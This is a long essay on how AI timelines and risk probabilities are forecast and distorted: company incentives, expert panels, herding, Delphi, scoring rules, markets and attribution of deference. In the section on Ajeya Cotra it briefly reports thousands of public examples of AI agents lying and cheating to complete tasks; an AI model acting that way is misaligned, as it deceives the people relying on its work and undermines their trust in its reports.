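The best evidence on company incentives comes from a panel of 339 experts who answer forecasting questions every month, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). *Introducing LEAP*, a 2025 summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares the panel's first answers with company leaders' public statements. In January 2025 Dario Amodei expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman thought AGI would probably arrive during President Trump's second term. Elon Musk said a prediction that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030 was about right. The median expert on the panel expected the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% by 2030.

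The gap could mean that leaders exaggerate, or that people who expect AGI soon are the ones who start AI companies. If working in the industry inflated all employees' forecasts, they should be more optimistic than economists or policy experts, but the panel's forecasts showed no sign of this. Of 408 comparisons between professional groups, 32 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20. But only 20 of the 76 industry panellists worked for one of five leading AI companies, so the comparison could easily have missed a difference confined to those firms.

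Some leaders' forecasts have already failed. In December 2024 Musk called it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, and it did not. But people with something to sell may still be more accurate than others, because the panel can be too cautious. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel's median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

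Claims that AI is dangerous may also serve commercial interests. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng wrote that a few founders had used the supposed dangers of their technology to interest investors, and that companies training large models had pushed governments to burden their competitors with regulation. The blogger Sean Goedecke describes a motive that can be sincere. Many AI researchers believe that whoever first builds a superintelligence will be able to stop everyone else, so they feel they must hurry in case somebody worse gets there first. That belief also suits their employers, and it leads to the same requests for money that Taylor described.

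### Which forecasts reach the public

Even if every forecaster is honest, the public may hear mainly from the most extreme. If 20 people's forecast dates for AGI have a standard deviation of 10 years and a journalist reports only the earliest, readers will on average see a date about 19 years earlier than the group's mean. If the journalist adds the latest for balance, the two dates will be about 37 years apart on average, compared with about 11 for two forecasters picked at random. Contests that reward forecasters for standing out would widen the range further.

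*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, shows how putting a single year in a title can make that date more prominent than the authors intended. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, explained in the discussion of *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that his median had moved to 2028 before publication, but too late to rewrite the story. A footnote on the front page said that the authors' medians were somewhat later than the scenario, which showed something like their most likely date. A forecaster's median and most likely date can easily differ. Someone may think 2027 is the most likely single year, at 15%, and still give an 80% chance that AGI will come later.

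Some people close to the subject were also confused about when others expected advanced AI. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a 2025 LessWrong post by a writer called Valentine, proposed that the community reconsider its focus on doom if little had changed by 2028. A reader objected that most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so an uneventful 2028 would be little evidence against their forecasts. Valentine had not known this, because almost everyone Valentine heard from was worried about the next few years.

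These are anecdotes. To show that the media favour extreme forecasts, someone would have to collect a fair sample of forecasts and then count how much coverage each received.

### Communities that expect AGI soon

Valentine mainly argued that frightened people can amplify one another's fear. Each describes how bad things look, the others confirm it, and the group comes to feel that the situation is always getting worse, whether or not it is. Valentine offered this as a possibility and admitted that it would be hard to disprove. People would also become steadily more worried if the danger were growing.

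A community can also become lopsided without anyone feeling pressure. If 1,000 people look into the case for imminent AGI and 900 find it unconvincing, most of the 900 will move on. Perhaps 9 of them will write a rebuttal, while 20 of the 100 who are convinced will write in support. A newcomer who reads these essays may conclude that the better-informed people are mostly convinced.

Funding is another source of pressure. One researcher who wanted to work on enhancing human intelligence recalled approaching more than five funders in these circles and hearing from all of them that timelines were too short for the work to matter. The funders may have been right, but applicants who hear this will learn which forecasts make a project sound worthwhile. Some members of the same communities believe that copying one another's forecasts has instead made their timelines too long, and neither side has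 good data.

Surveys show a large difference between these communities and other experts. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields gave a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI. Two months later, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Together with the panel's other answers, that implies a 50% chance by about 2057. The panel's demanding definition required AI to outperform the top tenth of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The definitions probably explain part of the 24-year gap, and deference, selection and real knowledge could all explain the rest.

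Short-term forecasts can help show whether an early date for human-level AI reflects more than group loyalty. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher 2025 scores on AI tests. Their test predictions could be proved wrong within a year. But someone who expects human-level AI later need not predict low scores, because she may think the tests measure the wrong things.

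### Should anyone publish a probability of extinction?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against relying on such numbers. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. One is to count past cases, as an insurer does with accidents among similar drivers. Another is to use a theory, as an astronomer does when estimating how often a huge asteroid will hit from physics and thousands of small impacts. The third is to point to a record of being right. They argue that only the third is left for extinction caused by AI, because it resembles nothing in the past and no reliable theory predicts it.

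Narayanan and Kapoor show that a forecaster's track record is very weak evidence of accuracy on rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two will differ on only one event in a hundred, and only slightly. Under the logarithmic score, a common way of grading forecasts, telling them apart takes roughly 1/ε⁴ forecasts, where ε is the second forecaster's minimum. For an ε of 1%, that is about a hundred million forecasts. Someone with an excellent record could therefore still say 1% when the true probability is one in a million.

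In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that such estimates are too high because AI research attracts people who think AI will transform the world. They also suspect that a high "p(doom)", meaning a person's probability of an AI catastrophe, has become a sign of commitment among people who work on AI safety. This is plausible, but they do not measure it.

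They also argue that scoring rules encourage an unsure forecaster to choose a number near the top of her range, because if she calls something impossible and it happens, the penalty is infinite. This distorts her forecast less than it might seem. If she thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, her probability should be about 5% even without a scoring rule.

Evan Hubinger's estimate in September 2026 revived the dispute. Bryan Cantrill, a computer engineer, argued on his blog, The Observation Deck, that the public has to trust experts on technology it can't assess, and that experts abuse this trust when they spread fear without matching evidence. He added that once enough experts are frightened, people start to mistake the number of frightened experts for evidence. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected to the estimate itself, arguing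 that when journalists hear "10%" from the head of alignment research at Anthropic, they assume an expert calculated it. Epidemiologists in the COVID pandemic could study infected populations and earlier outbreaks, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI. Gold wants people to keep warning about AI without made-up figures.

Some people who give such figures would partly agree. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own range is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anybody who estimates these probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). People also disagree about how alarming the figures are. Axios compared Hubinger's estimate to a safety chief at Boeing announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. Yet Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist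 because her p(doom) was only 15%.

The problem with Gold's advice is that words are just as easy to misread, and the misreading is harder to notice. Two ministers can agree that AI poses "a serious risk" when one means 1% and the other 30%, and not discover the difference until they have to fund something. Jacob Coxon had written only that AI "could" kill everyone, but Cantrill attributed Hubinger's figure of over 10% to him as well.

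A number also gives critics something definite to correct. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that its panel gave a 23% chance of very rapid AI progress by 2030. It changed its report after readers noticed that it had asked panellists what share of the panel would choose that description in 2030. A panellist who was certain that 23% would choose it would also have answered 23%, so the figure was not the probability of rapid progress.

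Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because others can see who is consistently right. Her argument is sound for forecasts of milestones but much weaker for forecasts of extinction. If one person gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years and another gives 1%, ten years of survival will favour the second by only 1.1 to 1, and if extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Published extinction probabilities are mainly useful for showing how much people disagree.

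Narayanan and Kapoor's position is milder than their title suggests. They ask forecasters only to explain how they reached their numbers, not to stop publishing, and they favour forecasts of milestones and economic effects. They object most firmly to governments restricting people's freedom because of numbers that reasonable people can reject. Narayanan also co-authored Murphy and colleagues' paper on the expert panel. The panel has since forecast the chance of AI directly causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

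One reader replied that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can say that restricting AI development would probably increase it. They place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, which is a defensible political principle but doesn't reduce the risk.

### If science is too slow

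Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasts many forum users were following in 2022, is far more worried about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor, yet she has some sympathy for their argument. In her May 2026 essay, she compares science to a court. A judge excludes rumours, even though they are some evidence, because admitting them would lead to more innocent people being convicted. Scientists likewise exclude many arguments that would persuade a perfect reasoner. In exchange, science produces facts that people can accept whatever they believed beforehand, and it helps keep cranks from steering policy.

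Cotra nevertheless thinks these rules have "a serious chance of getting us killed" because AI is moving so fast. She hopes that the speed of AI will also speed up the science, rather than concluding that policy should be based on speculation. Ten or fifteen years ago, people argued about whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run unsupervised. Those questions are now settled. Researchers also have thousands of public examples of agents lying and cheating to complete a task, whereas climate scientists waited decades for comparable evidence.

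She thinks there is "a shot" at a scientific consensus strong enough to support serious technical standards in time. One reader immediately asked how likely that was, and what probability she gave to extinction before 2040. The question was fair because "a shot" could mean 10% or 60%, and it shows how hard it is to keep numbers out of such discussions.

### Why the public debate may look more divided than it is

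Social pressure can push some forecasters towards caution and others towards alarm, because people mostly fear the judgement of their own group. Someone in a sceptical university department is safer forecasting that advanced AI will arrive late, while someone in an AI safety organisation is safer giving an early date.

The effect on public forecasts could be large. In the made-up example below, members of a university department and of a safety organisation privately expect AGI at a wide range of dates. In public, each person names a date halfway between their own and the one they think their colleagues expect. In the second column of figures, they are right about what their colleagues expect. In the third, the department's members think their colleagues expect 2055, and the safety organisation's members think theirs expect 2030, perhaps because the most extreme people in each group talk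 the most.

| | Private dates | Public dates, colleagues judged correctly | Public dates, colleagues misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department's average | 2045 | 2045 | 2050 |
| Safety organisation's average | 2035 | 2035 | 2032–33 |
| Standard deviation within each group | 10 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Chance that a random member of the department names an earlier date than a random member of the safety organisation | 24% | 8% | under 1% |

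The two groups' private views overlap a good deal, but in public they look like two camps, even though nobody has moved more than halfway towards their colleagues. People who are unwilling to compromise may say nothing, and if they are the ones who disagree with their group, the public overlap will shrink further.

The expert panel's results hint that something like this happens. Its economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy experts gave similar forecasts as groups, although members of each group disagreed widely with one another. In public, economists are seen as sceptical and people at AI companies as enthusiastic. But the study did not compare panel members' answers with what they say in public, and the public impression may come from a few famous economists and chief executives.

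To test properly for pressure from colleagues, researchers would ask the same people for an anonymous forecast, a forecast they would sign, and a guess at their colleagues' average. If this pressure affects forecasts, the signed ones should vary less within each group than the anonymous ones, and each person's signed date should be closer than their anonymous date to their guess about colleagues. If people also misjudge their colleagues as in the example, the groups' averages should be further apart when signed than when anonymous. If the anonymous averages are just as far apart, that would suggest the groups really disagree.

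People who change jobs could then show where such a disagreement comes from. Some observers have noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI companies and safety groups are based, often become more worried about AI. If they are only fitting in, only their signed forecasts will change. If they are deferring to their new colleagues, their anonymous forecasts will change too, and both will probably drift back after they leave. If they have learned something, both should change and stay changed after they leave.

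## Which ways of collecting forecasts reduce these pressures?

If the workshop chair had collected forecasts on unsigned slips of paper instead of asking whether anyone disagreed, the forecaster would probably have written down her 20%. Researchers have tested more elaborate versions of this method since the 1950s. Hiding names seems to protect people from pressure by a dominant colleague, and rewarding accuracy gives them a reason to be honest. Neither helps much when people haven't thought about the question or when nobody will learn the answer for decades.

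### Anonymous rounds

An early RAND project looked for the best way to combine the predictions of horse-racing tipsters, who found out within a day whether they were right. RAND researchers later developed the Delphi method, partly to keep dominant individuals and the fear of losing face from influencing a group of experts' conclusions. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes one of the first trials, in which seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000.

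In a Delphi exercise, each expert fills in a questionnaire alone. The organiser sends everyone a statistical summary of the answers, without names, and asks them to answer again. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which the organiser invites anyone whose answer falls outside the middle half of the answers to defend it or reconsider. The group's forecast is a statistic, usually the median, of the answers in the last round.

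Suppose again that eleven people at the workshop privately say 20% and the famous colleague says 1%. In a Delphi exercise, his 1% would be one of twelve anonymous answers, and he would be the one who had to explain his answer, because it was far from the rest.

Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed the experiments in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*. Delphi groups did better than a simple combination of separate individual estimates in 12 studies, worse in two and about the same in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and about the same in two. If Delphi made no difference, then excluding ties, it would do better in at least 12 of 14 studies less than 1% of the time, but in at least five of six about 11% of the time. So the evidence is weaker for the comparison with discussion groups, which is the one that matters for a workshop. Rowe and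 Wright also found no consistent advantage over other structured methods, so the benefit may not come from Delphi's specific procedure.

Even when names are hidden, people feel pressure to move towards the majority because they can still see where it is. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reported that answers usually converged markedly from round to round. Answers can converge without anyone learning anything. If everybody moves halfway towards the median after each summary, three summaries will shrink the spread to an eighth of its original size and leave the median where it started. Someone who sees only the last round will think the group is far surer than it was. Helmer-Hirschberg's procedure adds to the pressure by requiring a written defence only from people whose answers fall outside the middle half. Organisers can reduce the problem by asking everyone for reasons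 and by publishing the first round, the only one in which people answer independently.

Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), published by RAND itself, called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated and recommended more rigorous questionnaires. Rowe and Wright's review is more favorable, but the editors' *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* points out that there are few validation studies and that these often leave out important details of their methods. Laboratory versions are also often much simplified, so two studies of "Delphi" may have tested quite different procedures.

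### Large anonymous surveys

A single-round survey avoids the pressure to converge. In the largest such survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023, the forecast date for a 50% chance of machines outperforming people was 2047 across all tasks but 2116 across all occupations. Respondents had little reason to fear embarrassment, so the 69-year gap must have some other cause. Grace and colleagues also found a gap of more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022.

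The two sets of questions differed in small ways. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that no major disruption would slow science. Grace and colleagues also suspect that some people took "occupations" to include more physical work than "tasks", or forecast when businesses would adopt the machines even though the question was only about when the machines would be possible.

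Any of these might explain part of the gap. But if thinking about surgeons for a minute can move a person's date by decades, she probably had no settled date to begin with. Anonymity lets people report a view they have been hiding, but people with no view will give a quick guess, which can't be told apart from a real view in the data.

Researchers can partly avoid this problem by asking respondents about things they have seen for themselves. The survey asked people how far their own area of AI had progressed towards human-level performance since they started working in it. Projecting the median answer forward at a constant rate gave 19 more years. That is fairly close to the 24 years people gave for all tasks and far from the 93 they gave for all occupations. It doesn't prove that the earlier date is right, since the remaining progress may be the hardest.

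The survey also asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would outperform people at every task. Of these, 44% answered "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". The survey didn't ask in which direction they disagreed. A researcher who thinks her colleagues are more sceptical than she is could give the same answer as one who thinks they are less sceptical, so the answers can't show whether AI researchers misjudge one another's views, as language researchers did about scaling in 2022.

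### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute pays experts on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel $2,000 a year for about twelve surveys, to encourage more considered answers. In the first three, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each, according to Murphy and colleagues, and the written reasons averaged 92 words. The questions come with background information and past data, which should reduce guessing.

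Because the same people answer repeatedly, the panel can also show how opinions change. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the share of experts who thought AI's impact by 2040 would most likely resemble that of a "technology of the century", such as electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the spring survey the median expert gave a wide range of dates for AGI, with a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, assuming it arrives this century. The superforecasters' 50% date was 2047. In a survey that closed in June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050.

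Paying people does not make them all take part. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, made up 14% of the experts the institute invited but 28% of those who answered. Employees of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited and 8% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues gave the first group less weight and found that the results hardly changed. Reweighting can't correct for differences within a group, though. If the laboratory staff who declined had the most to lose by talking, giving more weight to their colleagues' answers won't show what those who declined think. Several panellists also skipped questions on which they had inside information, which is proper but removes some of the best-informed answers.

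The panel's question about the general pace of progress caused the most trouble. Panellists had to say what percentage of the panel would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030, and the institute at first reported their 23% for "rapid" as a probability. A blogger known as titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why this matters. Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose "rapid" anyway. Her best guess for the panel's share is then

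0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

The error can be much larger in the other direction. Someone with the same opinion of the panel who answers 23% believes rapid progress has only about a 4% chance. The question was also three and a half pages long, so some people probably lost track of what they were answering. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it.

The institute defended the design because it can score the forecasts by counting the panel's votes, even though people may still dispute in 2030 which description came true. It also said that one question out of 18 did not affect its main findings. Both points are fair, but many readers cared most about this question. titotal suggests asking people directly for their probability, even though that answer can't be scored, and then adding a second, scorable question.

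Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also objects that even the "slow" description had robots loading dishwashers in some homes by 2030, so panellists who expected less had no matching option. The description may also have led others to treat it as the minimum. The panel's AGI date needs careful reading too, because the question was when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists.

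Even a good survey can be summarized misleadingly. Good Judgment complains in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's summary of a survey on AI forecasting made superforecasters sound more enthusiastic than the full report did. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in how their views are presented.

### Why honesty pays in a scored tournament

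A tournament can penalize forecasters for hiding their views. The usual method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better. The table shows the score a forecaster can expect if she believes the event has a 20% chance of happening.

| She says | Loss if it happens | Loss if it doesn't | Expected loss |
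|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.200 |
| 1%, like her colleague | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 0.196 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.170 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.160 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.250 |

She does best by saying 20%. In general, if she believes *p* and says *q*, her expected loss is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

She can't change the first part, which reflects how uncertain the event is. The second part is the penalty for stating a forecast she doesn't believe, and it disappears only when *q* equals *p*. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

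The formula also penalizes small lies very little. If a tournament deducts $100 for each full point of loss, saying 10% when she believes 20% costs her an average of $1. She would gladly pay that to avoid an argument with a famous colleague, so scoring works best when the forecasts are also private. Murphy and colleagues cite earlier research in which people forecast more accurately under proper scoring rules than without that incentive.

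Murphy and colleagues warn that strengthening the incentive with a large prize for the winner can reward extreme forecasts, because a forecaster who gives the same sensible number as everyone else will not come first. Competition for newspaper space rewards extreme forecasts for the same reason.

Scoring rules also reward only the probabilities experts give, and *Tell Me Why* (2025) notes that no existing mechanism gave experts a similar incentive to explain themselves in ordinary language. This matters for deference because an audience given only "20%" can adopt or ignore it but can't assess it. The expert panel gives prizes for the written explanations that people and language models judge best, and keeps the criteria secret so that experts can't tailor their answers to them.

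### Distant dates and extinction

Scoring does little to discourage misstated forecasts when the event is very unlikely. In June 2026 the panel's median expert put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If there is no such catastrophe, the Brier scores of forecasters who said 0.08% and 1% will differ by about 0.0001. Saying 51% instead of 50% changes a score by about a hundred times as much. A forecaster could therefore overstate or understate a small risk tenfold with little effect on her score.

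Scoring forecasts of human extinction gives forecasters an incentive to understate the risk. A forecaster who thinks there is a 20% chance of extinction by 2050 will receive a score only if it doesn't happen, because otherwise no one will be left to score her. The best-scoring forecast will then be 0%, so a forecaster who cared only about her score would say 0% whatever she believed.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance. People can score forecasts on questions that settle soon, but those are rarely the questions policymakers most want answered. Half of their answer is to use clusters of early warning signs. In 2015, for example, experts nominated three early signs that AI would cause major disruption to white-collar work by about 2040. They looked for signs that were closely related to that outcome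 but not to one another, so that each would add new information.

Such signs are most useful if forecasters say in advance how they would respond to them. Suppose the workshop forecaster gives a 20% chance that, by the end of 2027, an AI system will do a bookkeeper's job for a month without supervision. If that happens, she will put the chance of AI doing any remote office job by the end of 2029 at 60%, and otherwise at 10%. Her overall chance for the 2029 outcome is therefore also 20%. In January 2028 her colleagues can score the first forecast and check whether she has moved to 60% or 10%. They still can't score the new forecast until the end of 2029, and in the 2022 tournament short-range accuracy was almost no help in judging whose long-range views to trust.

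The panel's forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems show how far a milestone can separate forecasters' scores. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of them by 2040. The 2023 survey's combined forecast didn't reach a 50% chance of AI being able to do so until about 2050. If AI succeeds by 2040, the squared error will be 0.04 for an expert who said 81%, 0.16 for one at the median and 0.49 for one who said 30%. If it doesn't, their errors will be 0.66, 0.36 and 0.09, respectively.

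Early results on such questions can be misleading, however. A question with a 2040 deadline can be settled before 2040 only if the event happens. Scores calculated before then will therefore include events that have happened and leave out those that haven't, which favors anyone who gave high probabilities across the board.

Forecasts with short deadlines avoid this problem. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's own published forecasts were also too slow.

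Even questions with short deadlines need precise wording. The panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute decided that this did not count because Anthropic had already released the models, so a forecaster who correctly expected governments to step in quickly gets no credit yet.

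### Markets, bets and AI forecasters

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 20 cents suggests a probability of about 20%. Traders who disagree with the crowd can profit if they are right, without colleagues knowing. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), a study of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms found that events in 12 subject areas generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased.

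Markets work less well for distant events because they tie up money. Suppose a contract on AGI by 2045 costs 20 cents and a trader thinks it is worth 30. She expects to make 50%, but over 19 years that is only about 2% a year, which may be less than a savings account pays. So she has little reason to correct the price, even if she is sure it is wrong.

A public bet is a simpler test. The workshop forecaster could offer to put $10 against her famous colleague's $90 that AI will be able to do any remote office job by the end of 2029. She puts the probability at 20%, so she expects to gain $10. He puts it at 1% and expects to gain $9, so he should accept if he means what he says. If he hesitates, he may be less confident than the word "absurd" suggested. But a bet ties her name to the forecast more firmly than a remark would, so it suits people who have already overcome their fear of being wrong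 in public.

People can bet on extinction if the doubter pays first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity is still here at the start of 2030. Taking such a bet is weaker evidence of a person's forecast than it seems, because the bet also works as a loan. Yudkowsky's amounts to borrowing at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which a person might do without expecting the world to end.

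A newer option is to ask AI systems. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Alexander also complains that prediction markets cover a small selection of topics and suffer from disputes over wording, whereas an AI system will produce a forecast on anything. It is not yet known how well these systems do on less ordinary questions, such as how one event would change the chances of another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a public dashboard that shows several leading models' estimates of catastrophic risks.

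An AI system has no career to protect, so fear of blame should not distort its forecasts as it does a junior researcher's. But it is trained largely on what people have written, so it may reproduce the biases in that writing. People may also defer to AI systems too much. If thousands of people take their estimates from the same three or four models, they will share the same errors, and their agreement will add little evidence beyond one model's answer.

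### Asking people what others will say

Another approach also asks people to predict how others will answer. In 2017 Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which they called the surprisingly popular answer. In their best-known example, most people say Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg.

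Suppose 65% say yes, and they expect 90% of people to agree with them. The other 35% know about Harrisburg but also know the mistake is easy to make, so they expect 75% to say yes. On average, people predict that about 15% will say no. In fact 35% do, which makes "no" surprisingly popular, so the rule picks it even though it lost the vote. The rule works because people who know the right answer can also predict the common mistake, while people who make the mistake don't suspect there is one to make. On questions ranging from state capitals to medical diagnoses, the rule made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote.

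The "surprisingly popular" rule, which picks the answer that gets more support than respondents predicted, seems well suited to a field where a few people may know something that the rest do not. In the 2022 survey of language researchers, 17% believed in scaling, while respondents guessed on average that 47% did. More people rejected scaling than respondents expected, so the rule would have endorsed rejecting it, an answer that now looks less safe. The gap may have come from the publicity that scaling enthusiasts were getting, which the rule cannot distinguish from ignorance.

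It is also hard to check whether the rule works for AI forecasts. Prelec and colleagues could look up the capital of Pennsylvania, and some of their respondents already knew it, but nobody knows when AGI will arrive. At best, the rule would find what a fully informed person would forecast today, and researchers have no correct answer to compare that with. They could test the rule on yes-or-no milestones a year or two away, but success there would not show that it works for forecasts about 2045.

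Karger and colleagues see particular promise in reciprocal scoring, a related method for questions that nobody can score. An organiser randomly divides very accurate forecasters into separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. The teams get their results within days, even for a question about the next 25 years. If everyone expects the others to think hard and answer honestly, each person's best strategy is to do the same. In the short run, the method's results have agreed closely with those of ordinary scoring.

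Reciprocal scoring doesn't reward forecasters for knowing something others don't. If the workshop forecaster believes 20% but expects the other team to say 5%, she will score best by writing 5%, so the scoring encourages the same herding that concern for reputation does. Karger and colleagues recommend treating such scores warily and checking them against real outcomes where possible. An organiser could also ask the forecaster separately for her own forecast, as titotal suggests for the panel.

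Asking people about others' views can also reduce embarrassment. Someone who doesn't want to admit to an unpopular view may be willing to say that a quarter of her colleagues hold it. Survey researchers often ask such questions for this reason, but they then have to work out how much of the answer reflects her colleagues' views and how much reflects her own.

### What anonymity costs

Anonymity lets a junior researcher contradict a famous one, but it also protects people who are careless or have an agenda. Suppose 90 people in a survey honestly put the chance of a catastrophe at 5%, and ten campaigners all write 90% to get attention. The average rises to 13.5%, while the median stays at 5%. This is a good reason to report medians, though doing so would not help if the campaigners were a majority.

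Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* argues for naming experts. The company says it has no anonymous raters because experts who have spent decades building a public reputation are harder to pressure or capture. It is advertising its own service, but the argument is somewhat persuasive about pressure from a client who wants a convenient answer. It is much less persuasive about herding, since an expert with a long-standing reputation also has more to lose by being wrong alone.

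An organiser can get some of the benefits of both anonymity and a public track record by giving each forecaster a code number. Colleagues can then see that number 47 has been accurate for three years without knowing who she is. But if forecasters can choose whether to reveal themselves, lucky ones may look skilled. If 100 people answer five yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about three will get all five right, and those three are the most likely to come forward. To prevent this, the organiser would have to publish every record or have people agree before the first question to give up their anonymity on a fixed date.

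## What can individuals and organisations do to make forecasts easier to state?

Anonymous surveys and scored tournaments help only when somebody organises them. People make most forecasts under their own names, in meetings, interviews and posts. They can still choose how to word a forecast, how to respond to other people's, and what to do when they change their minds. Employers and lawmakers have more influence over the consequences people might face for speaking.

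### Saying whose view it is

*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (Sam Clarke, 2022) proposes that people without time to form their own view say whom they are following and how, and that listeners ask them about this. One of Clarke's sample answers ends "I honestly don't know who to defer to". Clarke, who helped run the 2022 survey of whom forum users followed, suspected that few people who give a timeline have worked one out themselves, and that a whole community's confidence might rest on about ten people.

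A reader replied that in 2018 more than a dozen people had said AI was about to reach a certain ability. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted thought so. Some of those trusted people had heard it from others, and from Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. About a year later Hassabis proved right, so they weren't wrong to follow him. But it would have been a mistake to count their views as a dozen separate forecasts, because there may have been only one.

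Suppose the forecaster at the workshop says, "AI could take over a lot of office work fairly soon." Almost nothing that happens could show her to be wrong. A fuller version would be:

> "I put the chance that AI will be able to do any remote office job by the end of 2029 at about 15%. My own reading of the evidence gives 20%. I lowered it because a colleague who builds these systems says 1%, and I gave his number a quarter of the weight without checking his reasons. If an AI system does a bookkeeper's job unsupervised for a month before the end of 2027, I will raise my own 20% to 60%. Otherwise I will lower it to 10%."

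A listener who has already heard the colleague's 1% knows to combine it with her 20%, which gives 10.5% if both count equally. Combining it with her 15% would count the colleague's opinion twice and give about 8%. In conversation she could shorten this to "15%, or 20% if you ignore what he thinks".

A forecaster should also say whether she is assuming that nobody slows AI down. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it had been unclear about this, and that some of its forecasters had assumed one thing while its documents implied the other. If a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance without a slowdown, and sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would rule the event out, her overall probability for the event is 35%.

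The same update has a good example of attribution. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that the extra speed programmers get from AI was doubling about every three and a half months. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the project, used five months in his own forecast and said he was partly deferring to two researchers he respects, Eli Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who thought the doubling was slower.

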